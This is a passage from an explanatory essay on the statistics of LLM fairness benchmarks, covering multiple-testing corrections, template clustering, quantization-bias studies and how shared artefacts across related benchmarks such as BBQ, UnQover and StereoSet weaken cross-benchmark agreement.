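The team works down the table and stops at the first value above 0.05. This certifies one benchmark with the Bonferroni version and three with Fisher's. Both versions give the same answer in the last row because only one p-value is left, so the strict requirement doesn't depend on independence.

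Fisher's result happens to match the naive count, but it doesn't establish which three benchmarks have the effect. To identify them, Dror and colleagues recommend the Holm procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. Here it identifies only the benchmark with the p-value of 0.004, since the next p-value, 0.021, is above 0.05/3 (about 0.0167).

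A partial conjunction test can also certify more benchmarks than the naive count. Dror and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of two programs for analysing grammar on seven types of English text. Two p-values were below 0.05, four were between 0.08 and 0.10, and the largest was 0.17. The Bonferroni version of the test certified an effect on one of the seven types, but Fisher's method certified five, because so many p-values this low are unlikely to occur together by chance.

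The choice between one benchmark and three therefore depends on whether the datasets are independent. Dror and colleagues treat datasets as independent if they share no samples and neither is a transformation of the other. By this rule, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs are independent, but Discrim-Eval and DiscrimEvalGen are not, because DiscrimEvalGen extends Discrim-Eval. Using Fisher's method on dependent data is risky. When Dror and colleagues repeated their simulation with correlated results for two-thirds of the datasets, Fisher's method detected a nonexistent effect in 23% of the runs, compared with 4.6% for the Bonferroni version.

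Independence in this sense concerns only the chance selection of each benchmark's items, so two benchmarks can share a flaw even if they have no items in common.

### The cost in power

If a real effect gives each of three independent tests an 80% chance of a significant result, the chance that all three are significant is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. With five tests it is 33%. A study that requires significance on all five of its benchmarks would therefore miss a real effect about two-thirds of the time, even if the benchmarks were well designed and the effect were present on every one.

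Failing to reach significance on every benchmark is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect. Suppose a researcher initially thinks an effect is equally likely to be present on all three benchmarks or on none. If there is no effect, the study will almost certainly fail the requirement, and if there is one, it will fail 49% of the time. After a failure, the probability of an effect drops only from 50% to 33%, or to 40% with five benchmarks. To show that any effect is too small to matter, a study needs an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the effect is large enough to matter.

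In the study of question formats by Marcuzzi and colleagues, three of the four models that failed the strict requirement for gender did so because of a single small, nonsignificant difference. These models may have been exceptions to the pattern, or the benchmark may not have been able to detect a small effect.

The FDA recommends larger trials to make up for the lost power. With two independent outcomes, each test needs about 90% power for the trial to have an 80% chance of success. By the same calculation, three benchmarks need about 93% each and five need about 96%. The FDA rejects relaxing the significance level to 6% or 7% instead, since that would weaken the evidence for each outcome. It also advises trial designers to think carefully before requiring significance on more than two outcomes.

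When a study requires significance on every benchmark, adding a benchmark can make it less likely to establish anything, especially if the new benchmark is short. The quantization study by Marcuzzi and colleagues used 13,800 prompts from BBQ but only 140 from DiscrimEvalGen. If both had to be significant, the 140 prompts would largely determine the outcome for small effects, regardless of the number of BBQ prompts. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates how many items a test needs to detect a gap of a given size.

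Partial conjunction tests lose power for a related reason. They are designed for the worst case, in which some effects are enormous and the others are zero, so they are stricter than necessary in ordinary cases. If neither of two independent benchmarks has an effect, both will be significant only 0.25% of the time, far below the permitted 5%. Liang, Zhang and Janson (2024) describe a test in *Powerful Partial Conjunction Hypothesis Testing via Conditioning* that recovers some of this power by accounting for the sizes of the stronger results. It helps most when effects are small, but it assumes independent tests, so it isn't suitable for benchmarks that share items.

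### Items from the same template

All of this assumes that each benchmark's p-value is right, but on many fairness benchmarks a simple test makes it much too small. This usually happens because the test treats questions generated from the same template as independent. Suppose a model reads a question about a pensioner and a student and assumes that the pensioner is the one struggling with a ticket machine. It will probably make the same mistake if the machine is at a bus station or the student is replaced by a nurse, so a hundred variants of the question are closer to one independent observation than to a hundred.

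*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, discusses this problem and cites a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If each template has *m* variants and the correlation between the scores of two variants is *ρ*, then

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(m-1)$$

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would carry the same information. For a benchmark with 50 templates, 100 variants of each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 99 = 20.8, so the 5,000 items are equivalent to about 240 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of variants would raise this only to 250. Spreading the same 5,000 items over 500 templates, with 10 variants of each, would raise it to nearly 1,800.

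With a design effect of 20.8, the true standard error is about 4.6 times the naive one that ignores the templates, so the naive test's false positive rate is about 67% instead of 5%. On three independent benchmarks like this with no real effect, naive tests would all be significant with the same sign about 7% of the time, compared with about once in 32,000 studies for correct tests. If an effect is real on two of the benchmarks and absent from the third, it would still appear consistent across all three in about a third of studies using naive tests.

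BBQ has about 180 questions per template, and the 9,450 Discrim-Eval prompts in the quantization study come from 70 decisions. How much information this repetition loses depends on what the researcher tests. If two models get the same questions and both score poorly on the ticket-machine template, the difference between their scores may vary much less from template to template than the scores do. The relevant correlation is then between these differences.

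The remedy is to calculate clustered standard errors, which allow for the similarity of items within a group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a version for language models:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})}$$

Here *SE* is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the total number of items, $s_{i,c}$ is the score on item *i* from template *c*, and $\bar{s}$ is the average score. If items from the same template tend to score above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If their scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

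Clustering standard errors by template becomes unreliable when there are few templates. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and reports that with 11 to 20, a nominal 5% test has a false positive rate of 8% to 12%. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of whether language models share human illusions about time, is an example of good practice. Its 6,684 pairs of scenarios came from 115 templates, so the researchers clustered their standard errors by template and adjusted further for illusions with few templates.

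Asking the same question repeatedly causes a similar problem. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) studied pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero. They asked three models 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions five times each and compared the answers before and after pruning with chi-squared tests, which assume that the answers are independent. They report that 141 of 180 comparisons were significant.

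Many of these changes are too large to be chance, but some of the small ones are doubtful. After one kind of pruning, the share of stereotyped answers that Google's Gemma 2 gave to 1,840 questions about age fell from 20.8% to 19.3%. If all 9,200 answers (five per question) count as independent, p is about 0.01. If the model always gave the same answer to the same question, there would be only 1,840 independent observations, and p would be about 0.26. The right value is probably in between, and a test that compared the answers to each question before and after pruning would be better than either calculation.

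### Three benchmarks and benchmarks in general

Readers of a fairness study usually want to know whether the model is biased, and they take BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet as a sample of the ways to find out. The tests described so far treat the items as a sample but the benchmarks as fixed, so even significant results on all three benchmarks support a claim about those three only.

Mitterer (2022), in *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, shows how much this distinction can matter. The paper examines an experiment in which Block and colleagues emailed more than 250,000 Americans under typically Black or white names. Recipients were less likely to reply to the Black names (p < 0.0001), but the experiment used only ten names. Response rates varied nearly as much between names of the same race as they did on average between the two races, presumably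 because names also suggest other things about a person.

Mitterer repeated the analysis with the names as a random effect, which treats them as a sample of all the names the researchers could have used. The p-value rose to 0.087 for the general public and 0.155 for elected officials. Mitterer concludes only that ten names were too few to establish discrimination for Black and white names in general, not that there was none. Adding a million recipients while keeping the same ten names would not have helped much.

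Generalizing from three benchmarks is harder than generalizing from ten names. Suppose the effects on a common scale are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, and each benchmark has so many items that all three are highly significant. The study meets the consistency requirement, but if the three benchmarks are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect across all benchmarks runs from −0.04 to 0.16. The interval includes zero because three effects give very little information about how much the effect varies between benchmarks.

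Finding an effect on three benchmarks doesn't establish that most others would show it. If only 40% of all benchmarks would show an effect, three chosen at random would all show it 6.4% of the time. In practice, researchers prefer benchmarks that are popular, easy to run and in English, so the choice isn't random.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random in its statistical model, because researchers want conclusions about all the items and wordings they could have used. It treats language models as fixed, because researchers usually choose particular models on purpose and don't want to generalise to others. By the same reasoning, a team that wants to make a claim about bias in general should treat its benchmarks as random, and it will need many more than three. A team with three can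 still report that the effect is present on all three.

### Quantization and bias

Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, less precisely. A weight typically takes up 16 bits, and quantization reduces this to 8, 4 or 3 so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Researchers have tried for several years to find out whether this makes models more biased.

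*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) reviews earlier studies of quantization and bias, which had conflicting results. One found that quantization reduced bias in small models of an older type, and another got mixed results on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Studies of larger models found little change on CrowS-Pairs, more bias on Discrim-Eval, no change on a test of income predictions and more age bias on BBQ. The studies used different models, benchmarks and ways of extracting an answer, so it was impossible to tell whether the results differed because of quantization itself or only because of how the studies measured its effect.

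Hua and colleagues put 13 datasets with about 86,000 questions into a common framework. They tested ten models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and five quantized versions of each. For each dataset and social category (such as age or religion), they compared the bias score before and after quantization. They tested each change for statistical significance with a form of approximate randomisation, swapping "before" and "after" answers.

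Of all the changes, 17.8% were significant. If quantization had no effect on anything, about 5% would have been, so this is evidence that it had some effect. After a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%, 11.4% were still significant. The excess may be somewhat inflated, because swapping answers one question at a time ignores any tendency for questions from the same template to change together.

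The results are far from consistent, however. Up to 41% of the changes were significant on BiasLens-Choices, a set of polarising questions that the model answers while playing a role, but hardly any were on BBQ, StereoSet and two tests of financial predictions. Hua and colleagues list 224 significant changes for BiasLens-Choices, which is more than half of all the significant changes if they tested every combination of model, dataset and social category. The BiasLens-Choices score is the share of answers that are not neutral, so most of the evidence that quantization changes bias may concern how often a model declines to answer.

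The significant changes also centred on zero, with models about as likely to become less biased as more biased. This may explain the conflict in the literature. If quantization raises some scores and lowers others, a study with one or two models and a few benchmarks can easily find a statistically significant change in either direction. Significant changes were more common with heavier compression, affecting about 2% of scores with 8-bit quantization and 9% to 13% with the various 4-bit methods. Larger models were not reliably more stable than smaller ones.

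A score can also stay the same when many answers change. If 70 answers out of 1,000 change from biased to unbiased and 70 others change the opposite way, the score is the same although 14% of the answers are different. Hua and colleagues found changes at about this rate on BBQ and on a word-association test, even where the scores had not changed significantly. The highest rate, 21%, was on a set of multi-turn conversations. That figure is less reliable because another language model judged which responses were biased. In a check on three similar datasets, a human annotator confirmed only 64% of the changes this judge had detected.

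Most of the flips came from answers the model was already unsure about. On most datasets, fewer than 2% of the confident answers changed, compared with 10% to 20% of the most uncertain ones. A model that slightly prefers one answer can switch to another after a tiny change in its weights, and a small change to the prompt might well have the same effect. The flips therefore suggest that the original answers were unstable more than that quantization gave the model new prejudices, though they still matter to anyone who relies on individual answers.

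Some groups fared better after quantization and others worse. On BBQ, the quantized versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 gave 10.3% fewer biased responses about short people but 7% more about men. The average changes across all ten models were only −1.1% and +1.6%. The paper's introduction gives a wider range, from −14% to +18.6% "within the same model", but its results section attributes the two extremes to different models. Among so many groups and models, some extreme values would occur by chance.

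Rath and Maliakkal contrast the 21% with their own finding that heavy pruning made 47% to 59% of previously unbiased questions biased, and conclude that pruning is a categorically greater risk. The comparison is unfair because they counted a question as newly biased if even one of five answers was stereotyped, whereas Hua and colleagues compared a single answer before and after. The 47% to 59% also comes from models that had lost 70% of the weights in the pruned layers.

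Unlike Hua and colleagues, Marcuzzi and colleagues concluded in their earlier quantization study that quantization tends to slightly increase stereotyping and unfairness when models write out their answers. They tested four models with seven types of quantization each. On ambiguous BBQ questions, all seven significantly changed the score of Llama 3.1 8B, and six of the seven changes were increases. But on RedditBias, only five of the 28 quantized models changed significantly, and all five moved closer to the ideal of 50%. Significant results in the opposite direction are much stronger evidence than nonsignificant ones against a general claim that quantization increases bias.

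Marcuzzi and colleagues argue that the RedditBias results are misleading. RedditBias compares the probabilities of two sentences, and quantization made both stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences less probable. They infer that the models had become more uncertain, not less biased, and that the written answers show the true effect. This is plausible because a model that can no longer distinguish the two sentences will score close to 50%. But it is an argument for trusting some benchmarks over others, and significance tests can't determine whether it is correct.

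The results for written answers are not uniform either. In the DT-Fairness benchmark, the model predicts people's incomes, and the score is the gap between men and women. The original Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 6.1 points. Quantizing it with GPTQ increased the gap to 13.8 at 8 bits but reduced it to 0.2 at 4 bits, while another method, AWQ, reduced it to 0.6 at 8 bits. All three changes were significant. It is hard to explain why 8-bit quantization, the mildest compression, would have such large and opposite effects when it hardly changed the model's general accuracy. DT-Fairness has only 200 prompts, so a few borderline answers may be responsible.

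The two studies differ in ways that could explain their conflicting conclusions. Marcuzzi and colleagues found their largest increase on BBQ with 3-bit quantization, which Hua and colleagues didn't test. At that level, Llama 3.1 8B also lost about a third of its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Marcuzzi and colleagues also had the models write their BBQ answers, while Hua and colleagues chose the option to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token. If written answers are more sensitive to quantization, the same model could become more biased on BBQ in one study and stay the same in the other.

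## The objection that agreement needs independent errors

If every benchmark in these quantization studies had shown a significant increase in bias, sceptics of cross-benchmark consistency would still have had an objection. A significance test can rule out chance in which items a benchmark contains, but not a fault in the benchmark itself. Several benchmarks with the same fault can agree even if the model treats all groups alike.

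### Sampling error and systematic error

Medical researchers make the same distinction. Martin explains in *Error in Clinical Research* that random error arises because researchers can study only a fraction of a population, whereas systematic error comes from how they conduct the study and distorts the result in a predictable direction. For a fairness benchmark, the population is every item its authors might have written by the same method, and sampling error depends on which of these they wrote. An artefact causes systematic error because another thousand items written by the same method would have it too.

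Adding items reduces sampling error, but it also makes an artefact more likely to produce a significant result. Suppose a forced-choice benchmark's stereotyped sentences are slightly more fluent than the others, so that an unbiased model picks them 52.5% of the time instead of 50%. With 400 independent items, the model would show a significant lean toward stereotypes about 17% of the time. This rises to about 80% with 3,100 items and more than 99% with 10,000. The model's true score is above 50%, but it would be a mistake to attribute this to bias, because the difference in fluency causes it.

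A second benchmark guards against such a mistake only if it would go wrong for a different reason. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier call two pieces of evidence independent if most of the reasons why one might be unreliable don't apply to the other. Lawlor and colleagues require the same independence for triangulation.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, gives an example from physics. In 2011 the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Another experiment, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam but a different detector, so it could reveal a fault in OPERA's detector but not in the beam. The fault turned out to be in OPERA's detector.

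Benchmarks with different names and items can fail for the same reason. *CEB* (2024), a collection of fairness tests, took sentences from WinoBias, StereoSet, RedditBias and CrowS-Pairs and asked models to choose the less biased ones. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 refused to answer between 95% and 99% of the questions from each of the four. Its score on any of them would therefore rest on the few questions it answered.

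Bovens and Hartmann showed that two matching reports from a single source can be better evidence than matching reports from two independent sources, which seems to contradict the sceptics. They assumed that an unreliable source gives random answers, so a source that repeats itself is probably reliable. Claveau objects that faults in science are more often systematic. A researcher who calculates a misleading correlation twice with the same software will get the same misleading answer twice. If faults are systematic, two fully independent sources are always better than one source used twice. Benchmark artefacts are mostly systematic, since the same overly fluent sentences push the score in the same direction every time.

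### What three agreeing results are worth

The value of agreement can be calculated from each test's power and false positive rate. In *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) measure the strength of a significant result by dividing power by the false positive rate. This ratio is how many times more likely the result is if the effect is real than if it isn't. With 80% power and a 2.5% chance of a false positive in the stated direction, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.025 = 32.

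If three benchmarks have no artefacts and their sampling errors are independent, the ratios multiply:

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.025}\right)^3 = 32^3 = 32{,}768$$

Three significant results in the stated direction then favour a real effect by about 33,000 to 1.

Now give each benchmark a separate 10% chance of having an artefact. Assume that an artefact pushes the score in the stated direction and makes it significant 80% of the time, just as a real effect would. If there is no real effect, a benchmark without an artefact is significant 2.5% of the time and one with an artefact 80% of the time. The overall chance of a misleading result on each benchmark is

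$$0.9 \times 0.025 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.1025$$

and the ratio for three benchmarks falls to

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.1025}\right)^3 \approx 475$$

Finally, replace the three separate risks with a single 10% chance of an artefact that all three benchmarks share. If there is no real effect, the chance that all three are significant is

$$0.9 \times 0.025^3 + 0.1 \times 0.8^3 \approx 0.0512$$

If the effect is real, the chance is 0.8³ = 0.512, so the ratio is only about 10 to 1. Nearly all the risk of a misleading result comes from the shared artefact. The table shows how the three cases diverge as researchers add benchmarks.

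| Significant benchmarks | No artefacts | Separate 10% risks | One shared 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 61 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 32,768 | 475 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 34 million | 29,000 | 10.0 |

When the benchmarks might share an artefact, the second adds little evidence and the third almost none. More benchmarks of the same kind can make chance a less plausible explanation, but a shared artefact would produce significant results as often as a real effect would. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 1 divided by the probability of a shared artefact, or 10 in this case.

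Bayarri and colleagues multiply this ratio by the reader's odds on the effect before the study. For a reader who began at even odds, a ratio of 10 to 1 gives a 91% probability that the effect is real, so it is still useful evidence. A reader who began at 10 to 1 against would reach about 48 to 1 in favour if the benchmarks had separate risks, but only even odds if they shared one.

The calculation assumes that a real effect is present on all three benchmarks, that an artefact is equally likely whether or not there is one, and that an artefact doesn't change the 80% power to detect a real effect. The 10% chance of a shared artefact is an illustration, not an estimate, and the answer depends heavily on it. With a 1% chance, three significant results would favour a real effect by about 100 to 1. If the artefact always produced a significant result when there was no real effect, the ratio in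 the original example would be about 5 instead of 10.

The calculation also uses only whether each result was significant, not its exact p-value. A p-value of 0.0001 would be much stronger evidence against chance than one of 0.04, but it would not help rule out an artefact, which can also produce very small p-values on a large benchmark.

Real effects may also be less consistent than the calculation assumes. Suppose a real bias appears only in some situations, so it would produce a significant result on each benchmark only 40% of the time, while a shared artefact would still do so 80% of the time. One significant result then favours a real effect by 4.3 to 1, two by 3.2 to 1 and three by only 2.1 to 1. Each additional agreement makes the finding less convincing, because the artefact is more likely than the bias to produce significant results on every benchmark. Claveau and Grenier found a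 similar exception in their more general model, where evidence about different consequences of a hypothesis can confirm it less than evidence about a single consequence.

### Where the benchmarks come from

Nobody knows how likely two given benchmarks are to share an artefact, but their origins show what they could share. UnQover is a benchmark of questions that the text doesn't answer, such as this invented example, *Ruth sat next to Daniel on the train. Who was an architect?* In *UNQOVERing Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions*, Li, Khot and colleagues (2020) treat any consistent preference for one name as a sign of bias. They took the benchmark's occupations from earlier work by Dev and colleagues and its statements of prejudice from StereoSet.

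UnQover therefore inherits StereoSet's choice of prejudices. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these statements may reflect a specifically Western view of bias. A model that leans toward stereotypes on both benchmarks may be responding to some of the same wording. But Li and colleagues wrote new question templates and a new scoring rule, so a fault in StereoSet's scoring wouldn't carry over. For each question, the new rule combines the model's answers across both orders of the names and across the original and negated wording (*Who can never be an architect?*).

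BBQ draws on UnQover's design but not its material. Parrish and colleagues wrote every template from scratch and based each one on a bias documented in a source such as a research article or news story. However, they built on the definition of bias in question answering from Li and colleagues, who created UnQover, and they vary the order of the two groups because that team had found that order affects the answer. Their two important changes were to add a neutral option and to score the answer the model gives instead of the probabilities behind it. They expect UnQover to catch some biases that BBQ misses.

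BBQ also shares two authors with CrowS-Pairs, Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman, and both benchmarks focus on stereotypes in the United States. Shared authorship makes the benchmarks more likely to leave out the same things. This matters most when bias scores are low, because a model can have a prejudice that neither benchmark includes and still look fair on both.

*CEB* reuses existing material on a larger scale. It uses BBQ to test whether a model can recognise a biased sentence or select the less biased of two. It uses HolisticBias, a set of prompts that mention many social groups, to test how a model continues a text or replies in conversation. Its classification tests use census records, credit records and online comments. A study that reported bias on both BBQ and *CEB*'s recognition test would be using some of the same situations twice.

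Many of the *CEB* tests also depend on GPT-4. GPT-4 turned the BBQ questions into pairs of sentences, selected the HolisticBias prompts most likely to bring out stereotypes, and made them more provocative. It then rated the stereotyping in the models' continuations and replies, including its own, from 0 to 100. An error in its judgment could affect all eight of these stereotyping tests, two for each of four kinds of social group.

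In *CEB*, 20 volunteers rated 25 of the 100 outputs per test that GPT-4 had rated. On all eight tests, they gave GPT-4's writing a lower bias score than GPT-4 had given it. Averaged over the tests, the volunteers' scores were 9.9 for GPT-4 and 17.4 for Llama 3, while GPT-4's ratings were 15.1 and 16.6. Some of the difference may be chance because the volunteers rated only a sample, and *CEB* describes the human and GPT-4 ratings as generally aligned. But anyone who relied on GPT-4's ratings alone would have seen hardly any difference between the two models, and the eight tests would have seemed to confirm one another.

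The largest family of related benchmarks descends from BBQ. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a version for Bangladesh, lists Korean, Chinese, Pakistani and Indian predecessors, and *PBBQ* (2025), a Persian version, adds Basque and Japanese ones. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which introduces Spanish and Catalan versions, also describes two benchmarks that change the task. One turns BBQ into a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and the other uses it to test longer texts.

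These descendants differ greatly in how much they copy. KoBBQ, the Korean version, keeps some of the original templates, changes the target group in others, drops the rest and adds new ones about Korean stereotypes. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) follows the same procedure for the Philippines. The Basque version adds no new templates or categories. *BharatBBQ* (2025) has 49,108 examples in each of eight languages, or 392,864 in total. Significant results in all eight would show that a finding holds across translations, but not that eight unrelated sets of questions support it.

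The French version of CrowS-Pairs has 1,467 translated items and only 210 new ones. Even closely related benchmarks can disagree, however. KoBBQ found that a machine-translated BBQ measured bias differently from its own adapted version.

Researchers sometimes combine related benchmarks without discussing how one drew on another. Boufaied and colleagues list a study that uses BBQ, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs together. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024) compared 30 language models on BBQ, UnQover and StereoSet, which they call "three complementary benchmarks". The formats are complementary, since BBQ offers a neutral option, UnQover forces a choice and their version of StereoSet asks for open-ended text. But the prejudices in UnQover came from StereoSet, and the approach in BBQ came from UnQover, so the three are less independent than their formats suggest.

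### A correlation that depended on the dataset

*Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) shows how two measures of bias can agree on one dataset and not on another. Orgad and Belinkov trained several versions of an older type of language model to predict people's occupations from short biographies, including one trained on the original biographies and others trained on data altered to reduce gender bias.

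They compared two kinds of measure. The external measure was based on gender differences in the model's occupation predictions. The internal measure was how easily a researcher could recover a person's gender from the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. In earlier work, Orgad and other colleagues had calculated both from the same biographies and found a fairly strong relationship, with an *r*² of 0.567, meaning that differences in one measure accounted for about 57% of the variation in the other.

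Orgad and Belinkov then recalculated the internal measure on WinoBias sentences and left the external one unchanged. The *r*² fell to 0.025, which is practically no relationship. The same happened with the other external measures they tried for this task.

A sceptic would say that the two measures originally agreed because they shared the same biographies. If gender is unusually easy or hard to detect in those biographies, that could affect both measures. Orgad and Belinkov offer a different explanation, that an internal measure has to use data similar to the model's task. The artificial sentences in WinoBias may not bring out what the model learned from biographies. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because changing the dataset removed both the shared material and the relevance to the task. It also compared only a few versions of one model. But either explanation means that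 the first correlation didn't justify trusting the internal measure on other data.

Orgad and Belinkov recommend changing either the dataset or the scoring method while keeping the other fixed. This makes disagreement easier to interpret, since only one thing could have caused it, but it helps less with interpreting agreement. A researcher who uses one scoring method on five datasets learns that the result doesn't depend on one set of items, but a fault in the scoring method could still affect all five results.

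### How much partial overlap allows

Defenders of the consistency requirement can reply that benchmarks rarely have everything in common. Results from Jeong and colleagues support this reply, because BBQ and UnQover gave different results despite their common origins. On ambiguous BBQ questions about gender, models trained to follow instructions mostly chose the neutral option, but on UnQover, which doesn't have one, they leaned toward stereotypes.

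Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, treats independence as a matter of degree. A second witness who stood next to the first is less independent than one who watched from across the street, but still adds some evidence. Claveau had found cases in which slightly more independence made agreement weaker evidence. Landes traced these cases to inconsistencies in how Claveau measured degrees of independence, and showed that the cases disappear with a simpler measure. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* models random and systematic errors together. It still finds exceptions to the rule that varied evidence is stronger, but considerably fewer than in earlier models.

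The earlier calculation can show how much a partly independent benchmark adds. Suppose two benchmarks share a 10% risk of an artefact, as UnQover and StereoSet might, and a third has a separate 10% risk. The related pair favours a real effect by 9.9 to 1 and the third benchmark by 7.8 to 1, so together they favour it by about 77 to 1. If the third benchmark came from the same family as the first two, the total would be only 10 to 1.

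More often, the benchmarks share some faults and each also has its own. In the next table, each benchmark has a separate 10% risk of an artefact, and there is an additional chance that one artefact affects them all. The last column gives the highest ratio that any number of such benchmarks could reach.

| Chance of a shared artefact | Ratio for three benchmarks | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 475 | None |
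| 1% | 83 | 100 |
| 5% | 19 | 20 |
| 10% | 9.8 | 10 |

Even a 1% chance of a shared artefact removes most of the value of three otherwise independent results. Three benchmarks already come close to the upper limit in every row that has one, so a fourth or fifth adds little. Reducing the chance of a shared artefact from 10% to 1% makes three benchmarks about eight times as informative, whereas adding a hundred more benchmarks at the original 10% would leave the ratio at 10.

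## How wording, format and scoring can produce matching results

Answer formats and scoring methods pose a greater risk of false agreement than individual sentences do, because benchmarks are more likely to share them. An awkward sentence in StereoSet affects only StereoSet and benchmarks that reuse its text, but a scoring program that misclassifies refusals can distort the results of every benchmark a team uses it on.

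### Wording

Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, tested whether bias scores change when benchmarks are reworded in ways that should not affect them. They used two benchmarks about gender and occupation. Winogender resembles WinoBias and has sentences like *The plumber told the tenant that he would have to pay in cash* (an invented example). The researcher changes "he" to "she", and the bias score is the percentage of sentences in which the system then links the pronoun to a different person. BiasNLI has about two million pairs like *The surgeon bought a lamp* and *The man bought a lamp*. The system decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. "Neither" is always correct, so any other answer counts as bias.

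"The Tail Wagging the Dog" reports the effects of rewording sentences in two bias benchmarks, BiasNLI and Winogender, by adding clauses and adjectives, substituting synonyms and negating verbs. On BiasNLI, changing "bought" to "did not buy" throughout cut one system's measured bias from 41.64 to 13.40 out of 100 and reversed its ranking against a system based on RoBERTa. On Winogender, SpanBERT looked less biased than the small version of UnifiedQA on the original sentences, but more biased when the sentences had an extra adjective before the occupation.

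These systems are tiny by current standards, but small recent models are also sensitive to wording. Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, quantized ten models in five ways and gave them BBQ questions with five differently worded prompts. In only 14 of the 50 combinations of model and quantization method did quantization change the number of biased answers in the same direction with every prompt. If the directions were random, about three would have agreed, so some of the effects are probably real, but a team that used one prompt couldn't have told which.

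Wording is not especially likely to cause false agreement between benchmarks. Selvam and colleagues found that the same wording change could raise one model's score and lower another's, so two independently written benchmarks will often have quirks that push a given model's scores in different directions. Requiring consistent results is a good way to catch these quirks, but it is less good at catching a weakness in the model that many sentences trigger. For example, a system that links "she" to the nearest person, whatever that person's job, could look biased on any benchmark built from sentences that test which worker a pronoun refers to.

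Selvam and colleagues rebuilt BiasNLI 100 times, each time with a random tenth of its occupations. The scores of three systems overlapped so much that the systems' ranking kept changing. This is sampling error, which would be unlikely to recur in a separate benchmark.

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) reviews StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender and identifies a more basic problem, which is that many of the sentence pairs don't contrast a stereotype with its absence. The title refers to an item about Norwegian salmon that doesn't seem to express a harmful stereotype of Norwegians. Other pairs change more than the group mentioned, compare groups that aren't counterparts, or contain grammatical mistakes.

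Faulty pairs can make a biased model look fairer. Suppose a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in 70% of the sound pairs but has no consistent preference in the faulty ones. If 40% of the pairs are faulty, its score will be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%. The faults can also inflate the score if the sentence labelled as stereotyped tends to be better English. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs both relied on crowdworkers, who may have made the same kinds of mistakes for both. The two benchmarks could then give similar but wrong scores even if they have no sentences in common.

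### The mix of people in the test set

Orgad and Belinkov showed that even the sign of a result can depend on who is in the test set. Using the occupation biographies from their other experiment, they measured a model's precision separately for women and men. Precision for nurses is the percentage of people the model labels as nurses who are nurses. The researchers then correlated the gap in precision between women and men, across occupations, with the percentage of women in the training data.

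The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set. The researchers then balanced the test set so that every occupation had equal numbers of women and men, and tested the same trained model again. The correlation became −0.80 when they balanced the set by duplicating biographies and −0.89 when they removed some instead.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of nurses and wrongly labels 2% of everyone else as nurses, regardless of gender. The test set has 1,000 women, of whom 100 are nurses, and 1,000 men, of whom 10 are nurses. Among the women, the model labels 80 nurses correctly and 18 other people incorrectly, for a precision of 82%. Among the men, it labels 8 nurses correctly and about 20 other people incorrectly, for a precision of 29%. The 53-point gap arises entirely because fewer of the men are nurses.

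Balancing the test set removes this effect and leaves the model's mistakes. If the model labels women as nurses too often, it will wrongly give that label to more women than men, and its precision will be lower for women. The correlation is then negative, as Orgad and Belinkov found. The true positive rate, which is the percentage of real nurses the model labels correctly, doesn't depend on how many nurses there are. Its correlation fell only from 0.78 to 0.75.

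This artefact can easily recur in datasets that share no text. Two teams that collect biographies separately will both find few male nurses, because few nurses are men. If both compare precision, they will find similar gaps between women and men, even in a model that makes errors at the same rate for both.

### Neutral options

Frequent neutral answers can hide a strong lean, as the BBQ formulas imply. Suppose a model answers 1,000 ambiguous questions and gives 940 neutral answers, 45 stereotyped and 15 anti-stereotyped. Dividing by all the answers gives the usual score, and dividing by only the 60 that named somebody gives a much higher one:

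$$\frac{45-15}{1{,}000}=0.03 \qquad\qquad \frac{45-15}{45+15}=0.50$$

Both numbers are useful because the lower one reflects how rarely a user would get a stereotyped answer, and the higher one reflects how the model leans when it guesses.

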